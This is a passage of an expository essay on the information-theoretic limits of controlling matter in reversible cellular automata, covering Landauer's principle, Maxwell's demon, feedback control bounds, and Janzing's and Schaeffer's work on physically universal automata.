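A better interpretation of sparsity is that the builder knows where some of the empty cells are. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 cells are live and that the rule conserves the number of live cells. Now the live cells are all at random positions in the left half, and the right half is known to be empty. There are C(500, 100) possible starts. If a machine moves every live cell to the right half, there are also C(500, 100) possible ends, so counting does not rule out clearing the left half every time.

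The overall density is 10%, the same as when the limit was 2^(−108). The 108 bits come entirely from knowing that the right half is empty. They are gone once the machine has finished, because the right half is then as disordered as the left half was at the start.

In the general bound, c clean cells outside the pattern count the same as cells the builder chose, so the limit becomes 2^(a+c−k). Each clean cell can absorb at most one bit. If a finite random region lies in an infinite empty grid, the number of clean cells is unlimited and the bound no longer applies. Whether a pattern can then put the region in order depends on the rule, and some reversible rules allow any transformation of a region from outside.

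A commenter, Ben, described an AI in our own universe in similar terms. It needs fuel and a canvas for whatever it creates. It can use anything it finds in its environment as either one, but usually not as both, because the fuel has to end up randomized and the canvas ordered.

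## Where does the removed entropy go?

When builders put ten scattered beams into place, the beams lose at least 35 bits of entropy. If the laws inside the sealed chamber are reversible, the chamber as a whole loses none. Daniel C identifies three ways both can be true. The agent can move the entropy into its environment, for example as waste heat. It can measure the object it wants to arrange and absorb the entropy into its own memory. Or it may already share information with the object, in which case it can reduce the object's entropy without adding any elsewhere.

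The builders' blueprint doesn't help in this last way, because it is the same wherever the beams start. A delivery note listing where the lorry dropped each beam would help, since it shares 40 bits of information with the starting arrangement.

### Three ways to clear a bit

A single gate on two bits can illustrate each route. Let X be the target bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which we want to set to 0. A swap gate exchanges two bits. An XOR gate flips one bit only if the other is 1. Both gates are reversible because applying either one twice restores the original bits.

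| Gate | Entropy of X | Entropy of the other bit | Entropy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap X with a clean environment bit | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Swap X with a clean memory bit | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| XOR X with a memory bit that matches it | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

The two swaps are physically the same. They differ only in whether the agent can still read the bit afterwards, which depends on where one draws the line between the agent and its environment.

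In the XOR case, X and the memory bit start out equal. If both are 0, nothing happens. If both are 1, the gate flips X to 0. So X always ends at 0, and the memory bit never changes. Like the demon in Yudkowsky's table, the gate uses up mutual information, in this case 1 bit, rather than moving X's entropy elsewhere. Afterwards the memory bit is still random, but it is no longer correlated with anything, so it can't be used to clear another target.

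Clearing X this way requires a copy, and making one uses up a clean memory bit. An agent can make the copy by applying the XOR gate in the other direction, so that X flips the clean bit. The memory bit's entropy rises from 0 to 1, and a second XOR then clears X. Together, the two gates do exactly what a swap with a clean memory bit does. Using an existing copy therefore still depends on a clean bit that someone or something supplied earlier.

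### Maxwell's demon

Maxwell wrote in *Theory of Heat* that the second law is certainly true as long as people handle matter only in bulk. He then imagined a being that can follow every molecule in a vessel of air divided by a wall into two halves, A and B. The being opens and closes a small hole in the wall so that only the faster molecules pass into B and only the slower ones into A. B gets hotter and A colder, although the being does no work. According to the physicist Charles Bennett, people soon called the being Maxwell's demon because of its "far-reaching subversive effects on the natural order of things".

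Daniel C discusses a simpler demon, which lets molecules pass only from left to right. Suppose there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side. The left-or-right positions of the molecules have 100 bits of entropy at the start and none once all the molecules are on the right. A molecule's final position does not show whether it started on the right or came through the door. If the laws are reversible and the demon's memory is the only other place for this information, the memory must now hold at least 100 bits. A demon with a finite memory eventually runs out of clean bits and must reset some to continue.

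### Landauer's cost of erasure

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out what resetting a memory bit requires. He modelled the bit as a particle in one of two valleys, ZERO and ONE, with a hill between them. The operation RESTORE TO ONE has to leave the particle in the ONE valley wherever it started.

If the operator knows where the particle is, they can reset it to ONE without losing energy. A particle in ONE can stay there. A particle in ZERO needs a push over the hill, but the operator can recover the energy on the way down. But these are two different procedures, and a computer normally treats a bit the same way whatever its value. Landauer showed that without friction, no single sequence of pushes can bring the particle to rest in ONE from both starting positions. If one did, running it backwards would take a particle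 at rest in ONE to two different places, which the laws of mechanics don't allow. Friction makes the task easy because it turns the particle's surplus energy into heat.

Landauer calls an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. Resetting a random bit is one example. The bit of entropy removed by the reset has to go elsewhere, as with Yudkowsky's switch, and Landauer calculated that the reset gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 zeptojoules.

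Another of his examples is a computer with three bits, p, q and r. In each cycle, p and q both take the old value of r, while r becomes 1 if p and q were both 1 and otherwise becomes 0. Eight equally likely states turn into four, two with probability 1/8 and two with probability 3/8. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 1.81, so 1.19 bits must go elsewhere. (Landauer gives the minimum heat as 1.18 kT, but that is the number of bits. The heat is 0.82 kT.)

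Landauer believed that useful computers could not avoid such steps. A machine that never erased anything would fill up with intermediate results, and preparing enough blank bits to hold them would itself be a reset. This was too pessimistic, as Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, because any deterministic computation can run as a sequence of reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input. The reversible version need not use much more time or memory than the original.

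### Bennett's resolution

Physicists such as Léon Brillouin had argued that Maxwell's demon fails because measuring a molecule dissipates energy. In *Thermodynamics of Computation*, Bennett (1982) argued that the demon can measure without dissipating energy, but must dissipate energy when it erases its record of the measurement.

His example is a box with a single molecule. The demon slides in a partition, which traps the molecule in the left or right half. The demon records which half, so its memory changes from a standard state S to L or R. Then it inserts a piston on the empty side and lets the molecule push the piston back, which turns heat from the surroundings into work. The molecule can again move through the whole box, and only the demon's memory differs from the start. Finally, the demon resets its memory to S.

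The table gives the entropies in bits, counting only which half the molecule may be in.

| Stage | Molecule | Memory | Both together | Change in the surroundings since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition inserted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Molecule has expanded | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Memory reset | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The recording step is an XOR onto a clean memory bit, so the joint entropy of the molecule and memory stays at 1 bit. The expansion removes the correlation between the molecule and the record, and lowers the entropy of the surroundings by 1 bit. Resetting the memory returns that bit to the surroundings and requires at least as much work as the demon gained.

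If the memory isn't blank before the measurement, the new record overwrites an old one, and the measurement must release heat. Bennett still attributes this heat to the overwriting. Attributing it to the copying could suggest that all copying must release heat, although copying onto a blank tape need not.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton proposed a demon that seems to avoid the reset. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The first program leaves the memory in state L. The second can assume that the memory is in state R, so it can change R to L without erasing anything unknown. Both then go back to the beginning, and the demon has apparently gained work with no compensating increase in entropy. Bennett replies that both programs return to the same instruction, so two states have merged into one even though neither program contains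 an erasure.

Earman and Norton also posed a dilemma. If the demon obeys the second law, Landauer's principle isn't needed to defeat it, and if it doesn't, the principle can't defeat it. Bennett concedes that this has some merit and defends the principle mainly as an explanation of how the demon fails. The dilemma has less force in a reversible cellular automaton, because the rule prevents configurations from merging. The limit on demons therefore follows from counting configurations, without assuming a second law.

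### Fuel and canvas

In Bennett's account, blank memory is a kind of fuel. A tape of N zeros can do N × 0.6931 kT of work as it becomes random, or it can absorb the entropy of N random bits by swapping with them. This explains Ben's remark under Flint's post that the same material can't usually be both fuel and canvas. Swapping 100 clean cells with 100 random ones changes where the clean cells are, but there are still 100 of each.

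Material that looks random can contain hidden order. Bennett gives the example of seven identical copies of a random tape. A reversible machine can subtract one copy from each of the other six, digit by digit, which leaves six blank tapes and one random one. If each tape has 1,000 binary digits, the seven together have only 1,000 bits of entropy, so the machine needs no outside fuel to blank six of them.

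A tape with the first N binary digits of pi also looks random, but a reversible computer can turn it into N zeros because a short program generates the digits. No simple machine can do the same for a tape of coin flips. A machine that contained a copy of the tape could, but it would only be using the copy to clear the tape, as the XOR gate does. The two tapes differ in algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest program that produces a given state.

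### What feedback can add to blind control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit on what measurement can achieve. They compare two types of controller. A blind controller chooses its action without regard to the state of the system. A feedback controller measures the system first and chooses accordingly. If X is the system's starting state and C is the state of the controller after the measurement, then

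entropy removed with feedback ≤ the most that blind control can remove + I(X; C)

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit to the limit. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a proof that needs only a few steps:

1. Given a reading c, the system's remaining entropy is H(X|c). The controller now applies a fixed action to this narrower range of states, as a blind controller would, so it can remove at most the blind-control term.
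2. On average over the readings, the final entropy given the reading is therefore at least H(X|C) minus the blind-control term.
3. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state, so the final entropy without the reading is no smaller.
4. The entropy removed is thus at most H(X) − H(X|C) plus the blind-control term, and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

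Their main example is a random bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. Neither action lowers its entropy, so the blind-control term is zero. A controller with a perfect reading flips the bit whenever it is 1 and removes 1 bit of entropy, as the XOR gate does. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends up as 1 in 10% of cases and keeps 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which is also the mutual information between the reading and the bit.

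A controller can waste information too. Suppose it measures a normally distributed quantity with a sensor whose error has the same variance as the quantity, which yields half a bit of information. Subtracting the whole reading replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's error, which is just as large, so the entropy doesn't fall. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance, which reduces the entropy by the full half bit.

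The agent must also be able to act on its information. Wallace argues that beating the limits of ordinary thermodynamics requires both finer information about a system and finer control over it.

The theorem covers a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points out. For repeated actions, Touchette and Lloyd count only the information each measurement adds to the earlier ones.

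### The blind-control term

The blind-control term is the largest reduction that any one action could achieve from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. A small example shows why. A system has four equally likely states, and the controller has two actions:

```
start       1  2  3  4
action A    1  1  3  4
action B    3  4  1  1
```

Either action alone leaves 1.5 of the original 2 bits, so blind control removes half a bit from this start. If the controller first learns whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, which is 1 bit of information, it can choose A or B so that the system always ends in state 1. This removes 2 bits, which is more than the half bit from blind control plus the 1 bit of information. The correct limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, because blind control can remove 1 bit from a different start, as action A does when the system is known to be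 in state 1 or 2.

The blind-control term is zero if every action permutes the system's states, as leaving or flipping a bit does. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller needs information only because its actions are permutations. If it had an action that sends both 0 and 1 to 0, the term would be 1 bit and the controller would not need to measure anything. The term can also be negative. If every action doubles the width of the interval the system might be in, the controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step to keep the entropy from rising.

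A reversible rule permutes the configurations of the whole world, but the blind-control term can still be nonzero for some regions. Swapping a random bit in the region with a clean environment bit sets the region's bit to 0 whatever its value was, without any measurement. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the entropy of the controller and the environment must then rise by at least as much as the region's entropy falls. The blind-control term therefore includes whatever entropy the agent can export to clean cells outside the region. If all the cells outside are random and unrelated to the region, and the controller's memory doesn't change, the term is zero and each bit of entropy removed requires a bit of information.

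In the Game of Life, the term can be positive without any clean cells to take up the entropy. If a two-by-two square is equally likely to start with any of the 11 fillings that die out, Life removes log2 11 = 3.46 bits while the controller does nothing. The theorem still holds in Life, but there it doesn't imply that an agent has to measure or store anything. The size of the term for a useful task, such as clearing ash, depends on which machines can exist in Life.

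### How much can one observed bit unlock?

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agency, asked how many bits of optimization an agent can gain by observing one bit. Bits of optimization measure how much information about an arbitrarily chosen goal the agent can encode in the outcome. If the agent can leave or flip a bit, observing one bit gains it one bit of optimization, and one might guess that this holds in general.

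Observing one bit can let an agent write many more bits to a target, because the world may contain a lock. Suppose an agent sends a 1,000-bit message together with a guess at a hidden one-bit key. If the guess is right, the message overwrites a target region of 1,000 random cells. If not, the target stays random. An agent that has to guess can write about 500 bits to the target on average, and an agent that has seen the key can write all 1,000. Seeing the key therefore adds about 500 bits, and it would add more with a longer message, without limit. With a 50-bit key and a million-bit message, an agent that guesses writes only about a billionth of a bit on average, and an agent that has seen the key writes a million.

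This is compatible with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because the blind-control term allows for any start, including one where the guess happens to be right. In that case, overwriting removes all 1,000 bits of the target's entropy, so the term is already at least 1,000 bits.

dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, asks what happens to the lock in a reversible world. The message can't simply overwrite the target, because that would erase the target's old contents. It can only change places with them. For one bit of the message, dr s uses three gates and two helper bits, f1 = 0 and f2 = 1:

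```
if the key is 1,    swap f1 and f2
if the guess is 1,  swap f1 and f2
if f2 is 1,         swap the message bit and the target bit
```

If the key and the guess match, the helper bits swap twice or not at all, so f2 is still 1 and the last gate makes the exchange. If they don't match, f2 is 0 and the target doesn't change. Sending 1,000 bits requires repeating only the last gate. A single observed bit can therefore still unlock any number of bits, and dr s concludes that reversibility imposes no limit.

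Reversibility does change how many prepared cells the agent uses up. The 1,000 random bits from the target are now in the 1,000 cells that held the message. The agent had to set those cells beforehand, so they count towards the counting bound like any other cells in a known state. The key only determines whether the exchange happens. In an irreversible world, the lock could copy the message into the target instead, and the agent could reuse the message cells on the next lock.

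Applying the first two gates again restores the helper bits, because the key and the guess haven't changed. The post counts these bits as fuel, along with the message cells, because without this step they end up looking random to anyone who sees only them. With it, only the message cells are used up.

The agent also needs to know the rules, or at least the part that describes the lock. In a world of 2^20 bits, specifying one cell takes 20 bits, so listing the cells for the three gates takes 180 bits. With a more powerful gate that compares two bits and swaps two others, writing out 1,000 exchanges one by one takes 80,000 bits. Regular laws make it possible to write the same exchanges as a loop of about 90 bits, which is how a small amount of knowledge can have a large effect.

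One commenter on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* objected that a stolen password for a rich player's account in an online game is powerful only because the thief already knows the game. Another wrote that whoever built a switch with such large effects had already done most of the optimization. The author largely accepts the first point for rules written out in full, but doubts that it is a strict theorem, since rules can be compressed. The author also says that knowledge is this powerful only if the world is already set up to make it so.

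Incomplete knowledge of the rules gradually reduces an agent's control. In dr s's model, each gate the agent doesn't know about may change one of the bits it relies on, so the number of reliable bits falls exponentially. If 1% of the gates are unknown in a world of 2^20 bits, about 37% of the bits are still reliable after 105 million gates.

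## Can a reversible world allow complete control of a region, and at what cost?

An agent that knows the key to a lock can replace everything in a target region, but only because the world already contains the lock. A stronger kind of control would work on any region, using only what the agent places outside it. Dominik Janzing asked in 2010 whether any cellular automaton allows this. Schaeffer (2014), in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, constructed a reversible one that does. But in this automaton, no finite object can stay still on an otherwise empty grid, and keeping even one bit in place requires a steady supply of prepared cells.

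### Physical universality

*Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (Janzing, 2010) defines a cellular automaton as physically universal if it meets the following condition for any finite region and any function f that maps each possible content of the region to another. There must be some way to set the cells outside, and some number of steps t, such that a region that starts with content c has content f(c) after t steps. The same setting and the same t must work for every c, so the setting can't depend on what the region contains.

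The function might clear the region, flip every cell, or draw a house if the number of live cells was odd and a tree if it was even. Nothing travels faster than one cell per step, so only surroundings within t cells of the region can affect it in t steps, and a finite machine is always enough.

Janzing also considered a weaker requirement, the ability to put any chosen pattern into any region, but this is too easy to meet. If every cell in a row copies its left neighbour at each step, one can place the pattern far enough to the left and wait for it to arrive. But the region's old contents move right and never return, so no surroundings can flip every cell in the region whatever its starting contents.

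Janzing's own definition covers only one-to-one functions, but these can be used to carry out the others. For example, a builder can clear a region by putting an equally large empty region next to it and asking for a machine that swaps the two.

Janzing wanted a model in which the controller is the same kind of thing as what it controls. Many models of computation keep the program and the data in different kinds of cells, and do not describe how anyone could write the program. In a physically universal automaton, any controller is itself a region of cells, so a larger controller could set it up from outside.

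### Why universal computation is not enough

Life can run any computation, but it is not physically universal. A live cell in the middle of an otherwise dead five-by-five patch dies without affecting any other cell, so no machine outside the patch can carry out a transformation whose result depends on whether that cell was alive.

Aaronson's blog post *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, which shares its title with Schaeffer's paper, describes an "egghead" problem. A world might contain computers that can search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture but can't build a shelter against a hail of live cells, or even detect whether the hail is falling. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes a similar limit in a one-dimensional automaton that is computationally universal but can't sustain non-trivial self-replication.

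A rule can be reversible and computationally universal and still not allow complete control of a region. The billiard-ball rule, for example, allows impenetrable walls. Suppose a region contains a hollow box made of these walls, and a ball may or may not be bouncing inside it. No signal can cross the walls, so nothing outside can respond to the ball or remove it. The Single Rotation Rule fails for a similar reason. Some of its patterns never change, no matter what hits them, so nothing outside a region can clear it if it contains one.

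### Schaeffer's automaton

Schaeffer's rule is a block rule and differs from the billiard-ball rule only for blocks with two live cells:

| Live cells in the block | Billiard-ball rule | Schaeffer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Moves to the opposite corner | Moves to the opposite corner |
| Two on a diagonal | Switch to the other diagonal | No change |
| Two side by side | No change | Both move to their opposite corners |
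| None, three or four | No change | No change |

The rule is easier to understand if we think of live cells as particles that travel diagonally. One or two particles in a block cross it. Two on the same diagonal trade places, which looks like no change. If there are three, two of them meet head-on and pass through each other, while the third turns back.

This collision is also a logic gate. The third particle turns back only if both of the others are present, which is AND. It keeps going if at least one is missing, which is NAND, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

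Walls are impossible in this world. Under the billiard-ball rule, a square of four live cells that straddles two blocks never changes. Under Schaeffer's rule, it breaks up immediately:

```
step 0          step 1          step 2

. . . . . .     . . . . . .     # . . . . #
. . # # . .     . # . . # .     . . . . . .
. . # # . .     . # . . # .     . . . . . .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .     # . . . . #
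```

In the first step, the left and right halves of the square are in different blocks, and each half moves to the far side of its block. In the second step, each particle is alone in its block and moves to the opposite corner. From then on, they fly away in four directions.

### Why everything flies apart

The same thing happens to every finite pattern. Janzing and Wocjan (2018), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, rely heavily on this result, which Schaeffer proved and which they call the Diffusion Theorem. If a pattern occupies a square s cells wide and the rest of the grid is empty, the square is empty after s steps and stays empty. (They treat each two-by-two block as one cell and two updates as one step. The theorem also holds for the original cells and updates if the square consists of whole blocks.)

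The short proof here is adapted from one that Salo and Törmä give for their own rule in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. We number the square's columns 0 to s − 1 from west to east and consider all particles moving north-east or south-east.

1. At the start, none of these eastbound particles is west of column 0.
2. At each step, an eastbound particle either moves one column east or turns back and becomes westbound.
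3. A westbound particle can turn east only in a block with at least three particles. At least one of these must be eastbound, so the turn can't happen behind the last eastbound particle. The particle that turns is also one column ahead of the eastbound one it met.
4. So after t steps, there are no eastbound particles west of column t. After s steps, all of them have left the square.

The mirror image of this argument shows that the westbound particles have left on the other side.

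According to Aaronson, any finite pattern soon turns into four unchanging clouds of particles that move apart forever. Unlike Life, the automaton therefore can't run an endless computation from a finite pattern on an empty grid. It can run any logic circuit of a fixed size if the builder supplies enough particles, which is all that physical universality requires.

### How a machine transforms a region

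The scattering makes control possible because it brings the region's contents out to where a machine can reach them. Schaeffer (2015), in *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton*, describes a recipe that all the constructions known at the time share. For the 2014 automaton it works roughly like this:

1. The builder leaves the cells near the region empty, so the contents fly out in four clouds. Because the rule is reversible, the clouds still determine what the region contained.
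2. Other particles, which the builder placed farther out, meet the clouds and redirect them.
3. Logic gates work out the original content c from the clouds.
4. More gates compute f(c).
5. The machine sends new clouds towards the region, which converge there and form f(c) at exactly step t.

The last step also relies on reversibility. Patterns scatter when the rule runs backwards too, so running it backwards from any desired content gives clouds that will converge on the region and form that content. The machine has to produce these clouds from the bits it has computed.

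The machine consists entirely of moving particles, because nothing can stand still. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the region and the number of gates needed for f. Schaeffer also implemented the construction in Golly, a cellular automaton simulator.

The definition requires the region to contain f(c) at step t, but doesn't require f(c) to remain there. If the surroundings are empty by then, the new content starts to fly apart at once. A builder in this world could turn any heap of beams into a house, but the house would collapse immediately without further help.

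### A version in one dimension

Schaeffer left open whether a row of cells could be physically universal, and Salo and Törmä answered yes in 2015. Their particles move left or right at one or two cells per step. Each cell has room for four particles, one for each speed and direction, and each place is either full or empty, so a cell has 2^4 = 16 states. Any slow particle reverses direction if its cell holds both fast particles, and any fast particle does so if its cell holds both slow ones.

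The builder doesn't know the region's contents, so Salo and Törmä give each possible particle a logical statement that is true if the particle is there. For example, suppose a fast particle is certain to enter a cell from the left. Another fast particle enters from the right only if statement B is true, and a slow particle enters from the left only if statement A is true. The slow particle turns round if it meets both fast ones. It therefore leaves to the left if A and B are both true, and to the right if A is true and B is false.

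A region of n cells starts with 4n unknown bits. Collisions stop after about n/2 steps, leaving at most 6n possible particles, each with its own statement. The builder adds helper particles to redirect these one at a time, keeping the helpers off certain paths at every stage so that a helper for one particle can't disturb another. The rest of the construction follows Schaeffer's method.

### Where the region's information goes

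In a physically universal automaton, a builder can clear any region, whatever it contains, by setting up the surroundings in advance. This is consistent with the counting bound, which limits what a pattern can do in random surroundings.

Suppose a two-by-two square fills one block of Schaeffer's automaton, all 16 possible patterns in the square are equally likely, and the cells around it are empty. After two steps, the square is empty in all 16 cases. The four cells diagonally outside its corners now hold a different pattern for each starting pattern, so all 4 bits of information are still in the world. In Life, the same 16 starting patterns lead to only two results, and 3.1 of the 4 bits are lost.

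A random square of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 bits of entropy. If all cells within 100 cells of the square are empty, the square is clear after 100 steps. This method uses 300² − 100² = 80,000 empty cells, while the counting bound requires only 10,000.

If the function is one-to-one, such as flipping every cell, the region can keep all its information. But in Schaeffer's definition, the final state of the surroundings may still depend on what the region contained. Salo and Törmä outline another one-dimensional automaton that avoids this. For any one-to-one function, its machines end up in the same state whatever the input was, so none of the region's entropy stays outside. That state may differ from the one the machine started in, so the machine may not be ready to be used again.

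### No finite program holds a region forever

Janzing proved that in a physically universal automaton, no finite program can bring a region into a chosen state and keep it there forever if the program has to work whatever the rest of the grid contains.

Suppose such a program exists, and the region has reached its final state by step T. Treat the region and the program as one area, and choose a second area of the same shape more than T cells away. By physical universality, some setting of all the other cells swaps the contents of the two areas. The swap takes more than T steps because nothing travels faster than one cell per step.

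Now suppose the part of the second area that corresponds to the region starts in a state other than the chosen one. The swap puts that state in the region, which the program was supposed to prevent. Since the program was supposed to work with any surroundings, including those that make the swap, it cannot exist.

### Easy control lets entropy in

Janzing's second result concerns a region whose surroundings are completely random. Suppose that p particular cells, set in the right way, would swap the region's contents with those of an equally large area next to it. These cells are in the right state by chance with probability 2^(−p), in which case the swap fills the region with random cells. A region of r two-state cells therefore has at least r × 2^(−p) bits of entropy after the swap time, even if its contents were known exactly at the start.

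For a region of 1,000 cells and a program of five, the theorem guarantees that at least about 31 bits of entropy leak in. With a program of 20 cells, the minimum is only about a thousandth of a bit. So the theorem guarantees a significant leak only if control is extremely easy. The actual leak may be larger, since the theorem covers only one program at one moment.

Janzing and Wocjan prove a related statement for every physically universal automaton. If a region holds a known pattern and every configuration of its surroundings has some chance of occurring, then for any other pattern there is a time at which the region has some chance of holding it. This is because some finite arrangement of outside cells would make the change, and random surroundings might contain that arrangement. The theorem rules out impenetrable walls, but it doesn't establish how soon a pattern is likely to change, and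 the chance of a given change could be extremely small.

### Which cells count towards the cost

Theorists usually measure the space a computation needs by counting the cells it writes on. Janzing counts every cell whose state matters, including those that only have to be empty so that nothing disturbs the machine.

The reason is thermodynamic. Janzing assumes that the world is random except where someone has put it in order. By Landauer's principle, setting a cell whose state is unknown takes a minimum amount of energy, even just to empty it. Emptying an infinite grid would be like cooling the whole world to absolute zero.

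In Life, a row of three live cells turns into a column and back forever if the rest of the grid is empty. But Janzing and Wocjan point out that in unknown surroundings, something may eventually drift in and destroy it, so guaranteeing that it runs forever might require controlling the whole grid.

The number of cells can overstate how much must be specified if several settings would work. Janzing therefore also defines a finer measure, minus log2 of the fraction of all configurations that would work. If any of four settings of ten cells will do, the measure is log2 (1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits instead of 10. This is the same formula as for bits of steering, applied here to the starting configuration.

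Janzing and Wocjan concede that counting cells is an oversimplification. In a very cold world, almost all cells would already be empty, so an empty cell would require few resources and a live one many. But at any temperature above zero, ensuring that n cells are all empty still takes resources proportional to n. They are mainly interested in how the required resources grow with the number of operations, which doesn't depend on these details.

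### Repeating an operation behind walls

In a physically universal automaton, one preparation can carry out any finite sequence of operations. To do f and then g, the builder first designs a machine for g, then a larger machine that does f to the region and assembles the machine for g around it. In longer sequences, each machine likewise builds the next. Janzing and Wocjan ask whether the number of prepared cells per operation can approach zero as the sequence gets longer, as it would have to in a true thermodynamic cycle.

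In the billiard-ball rule it can. Janzing and Wocjan describe a walled device that switches a cell on and off forever. Here is one such device, with 20 live cells as a wall around a single block:

```
first state       second state

. . . # # .       . . . # # .
# # # # # .       # # # # # .
# # # . # .       # # . # # .
. # . # # #       . # # . # #
. # # # # #       . # # # # #
. # # . . .       . # # . . .
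```

The two live cells in the middle switch from one diagonal to the other at every second step. All other blocks that contain wall cells have at least two live cells side by side, under both partitions, and the rule never changes such a block. The dots outside the wall can therefore be live or dead without affecting the device. The device needs 24 prepared cells, 20 for the wall and four for the middle, however long it runs.

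But the wall has to be there from the start. Nothing inside the billiard-ball world could build it, for the same reason that nothing can build the indestructible patterns of the Single Rotation Rule. No one outside the wall could change what the device does.

### Repeating an operation without walls

Schaeffer's automaton has no walls to shield a region from its surroundings. Janzing and Wocjan describe a simple way to switch a cell on and off in this automaton by sending a diagonal line of particles, separated by gaps, through it. For n cycles, this takes n particles and n gaps, plus empty cells around the line to prevent collisions. They also prove that in any design the number of prepared cells must grow at least in proportion to n.

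The Diffusion Theorem shows that the device must be large. A device that has to restore a bit after t steps, whatever lies outside it, must work even when everything outside is empty. If the device and the bit fitted inside a square less than t cells wide, the square would be empty by step t, and the bit would be gone. The device must therefore span at least t cells.

It could still consist of a few prepared cells scattered over a wide area. To rule this out for repeated operations, Janzing and Wocjan consider a device that restores one bit n times. They again assume everything outside is empty, and they mark every cell of the device and the bit's block as possibly live.

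Using Schaeffer's analysis of the rule, they show that these marks travel in straight diagonal lines and never turn back, so each mark can pass through the target cell only once. When a real particle turns back, it continues along the line of another mark. If the bit is 1, the cell has to be live n times, so there must be at least n marks. They fill at least n/4 blocks, one of which is the bit's own, so the device needs at least n/4 − 1 prepared blocks.

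Restoring a bit a million times in Schaeffer's automaton thus requires at least 249,999 blocks, or nearly a million of the original two-state cells. Each further restoration adds about one cell to this minimum. Since switching a bit twice restores it, the minimum for repeated switching also grows in proportion to the number of cycles. For Salo and Törmä's one-dimensional rule, Janzing and Wocjan show that a device's width must grow in proportion to the number of operations, but they don't give a similar bound on its number of cells.

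### Control against protection

Janzing and Wocjan think that being able to control everything makes it impossible to protect information. A region can be controlled from outside only if it interacts with its surroundings, and unknown surroundings can disturb it through the same interaction. Walls in the billiard-ball rule block this interaction, so they protect the region inside from disturbance but also prevent anyone outside from controlling or repairing it.

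The known theorems support only part of this picture. Every physically universal automaton rules out perfect, permanent protection by a finite program, but imperfect protection might require few resources. A pattern that survives for a trillion steps on average, with only a few prepared cells around it, would be compatible with Janzing's theorems. Schaeffer's automaton requires many resources because everything in it flies apart, and Schaeffer asked whether a physically universal automaton could exist without this property. Janzing and Wocjan leave open whether one could repeat operations with the resources needed per operation approaching zero.

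Janzing has a more general argument for a high cost, but it needs an extra assumption. Suppose an automaton is weakly mixing, which means roughly that, on average over long waiting times, a region's later state is statistically unrelated to its earlier state. If a pattern of m two-state cells can be restored k times at regular intervals, for every sufficiently long interval, then the cost averaged over those intervals is at least m × k bits. Restoring a ten-cell pattern 1,000 times would cost at least 10,000 bits on average, though the cost for a well-chosen interval could be much lower. Janzing did not know whether physical universality implies this kind of mixing, and he called the result's physical relevance speculative.

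Later work has extended physical universality to other kinds of systems. Schaeffer constructed a quantum version in 2015. *A Physically Universal Turing Machine* (Salo and Törmä, 2020) describes a machine with five internal states and a single head that moves around a two-dimensional grid of bits. The head changes only nearby cells, so the rest of the grid stays unchanged until the head arrives. This machine seems to disturb stored information much less than Schaeffer's automaton does.

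However, physical universality is defined differently here. It covers only regions that contain the head, because nothing can happen in the others, and it excludes certain sets of starting patterns. The head eventually leaves every finite region, which Salo and Törmä note is necessary for this kind of universality. So the machine doesn't answer Janzing and Wocjan's question about cellular automata, but it suggests that some forms of complete control may not require the extreme instability of Schaeffer's world.

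### Control with clumsy hands

The machines in these proofs need every cell to be set exactly, and Aaronson describes Schaeffer's construction as wildly sensitive to noise. But people control single atoms by moving large instruments with unsteady hands. Janzing (2018), in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, asks whether any automaton would allow complete control of a region by someone who can set only the large-scale properties of its surroundings.

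He divides the surroundings into large areas, like pieces of different materials. The builder specifies only the density of each cell state in each area, within some tolerance. Every arrangement that meets the specification has to work.

Suppose the job is to flip one particular cell and leave the cell to its right unchanged. An arrangement that meets the specification with room to spare will still meet it when shifted one cell to the right. In an area 1,000 cells wide, the shift replaces only one column in a thousand, so the densities change by at most 0.1 percentage points. The shifted arrangement should therefore also leave the right-hand cell unchanged. But the rule is the same everywhere, so shifting the arrangement shifts its effect, and it now flips the right-hand cell. This is a contradiction, so no such specification exists.

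The proof doesn't use reversibility, and it applies to any description of the surroundings that a one-cell shift would not affect. It shows that a coarse description can't pick out an exact location, but it doesn't exclude tasks in which a one-cell shift makes no difference, such as clearing most of a wide area whose exact edges don't matter. Counting doesn't exclude such tasks either, because coarse descriptions can supply plenty of order. If the builder guarantees only that at most 1% of the surrounding cells are live, each surrounding cell can still take up as much as 0.919 bits.

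Janzing suggests that a better definition of control would specify the target's position relative to the machine. A person who positions a microscope roughly can still use it to move one atom past another. But he sees no obvious way to define a machine's position to within one cell. If some of its parts shift by one cell while others stay put or change shape slightly, it is unclear whether the whole machine has moved.

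## Can order last when a reversible world is noisy?

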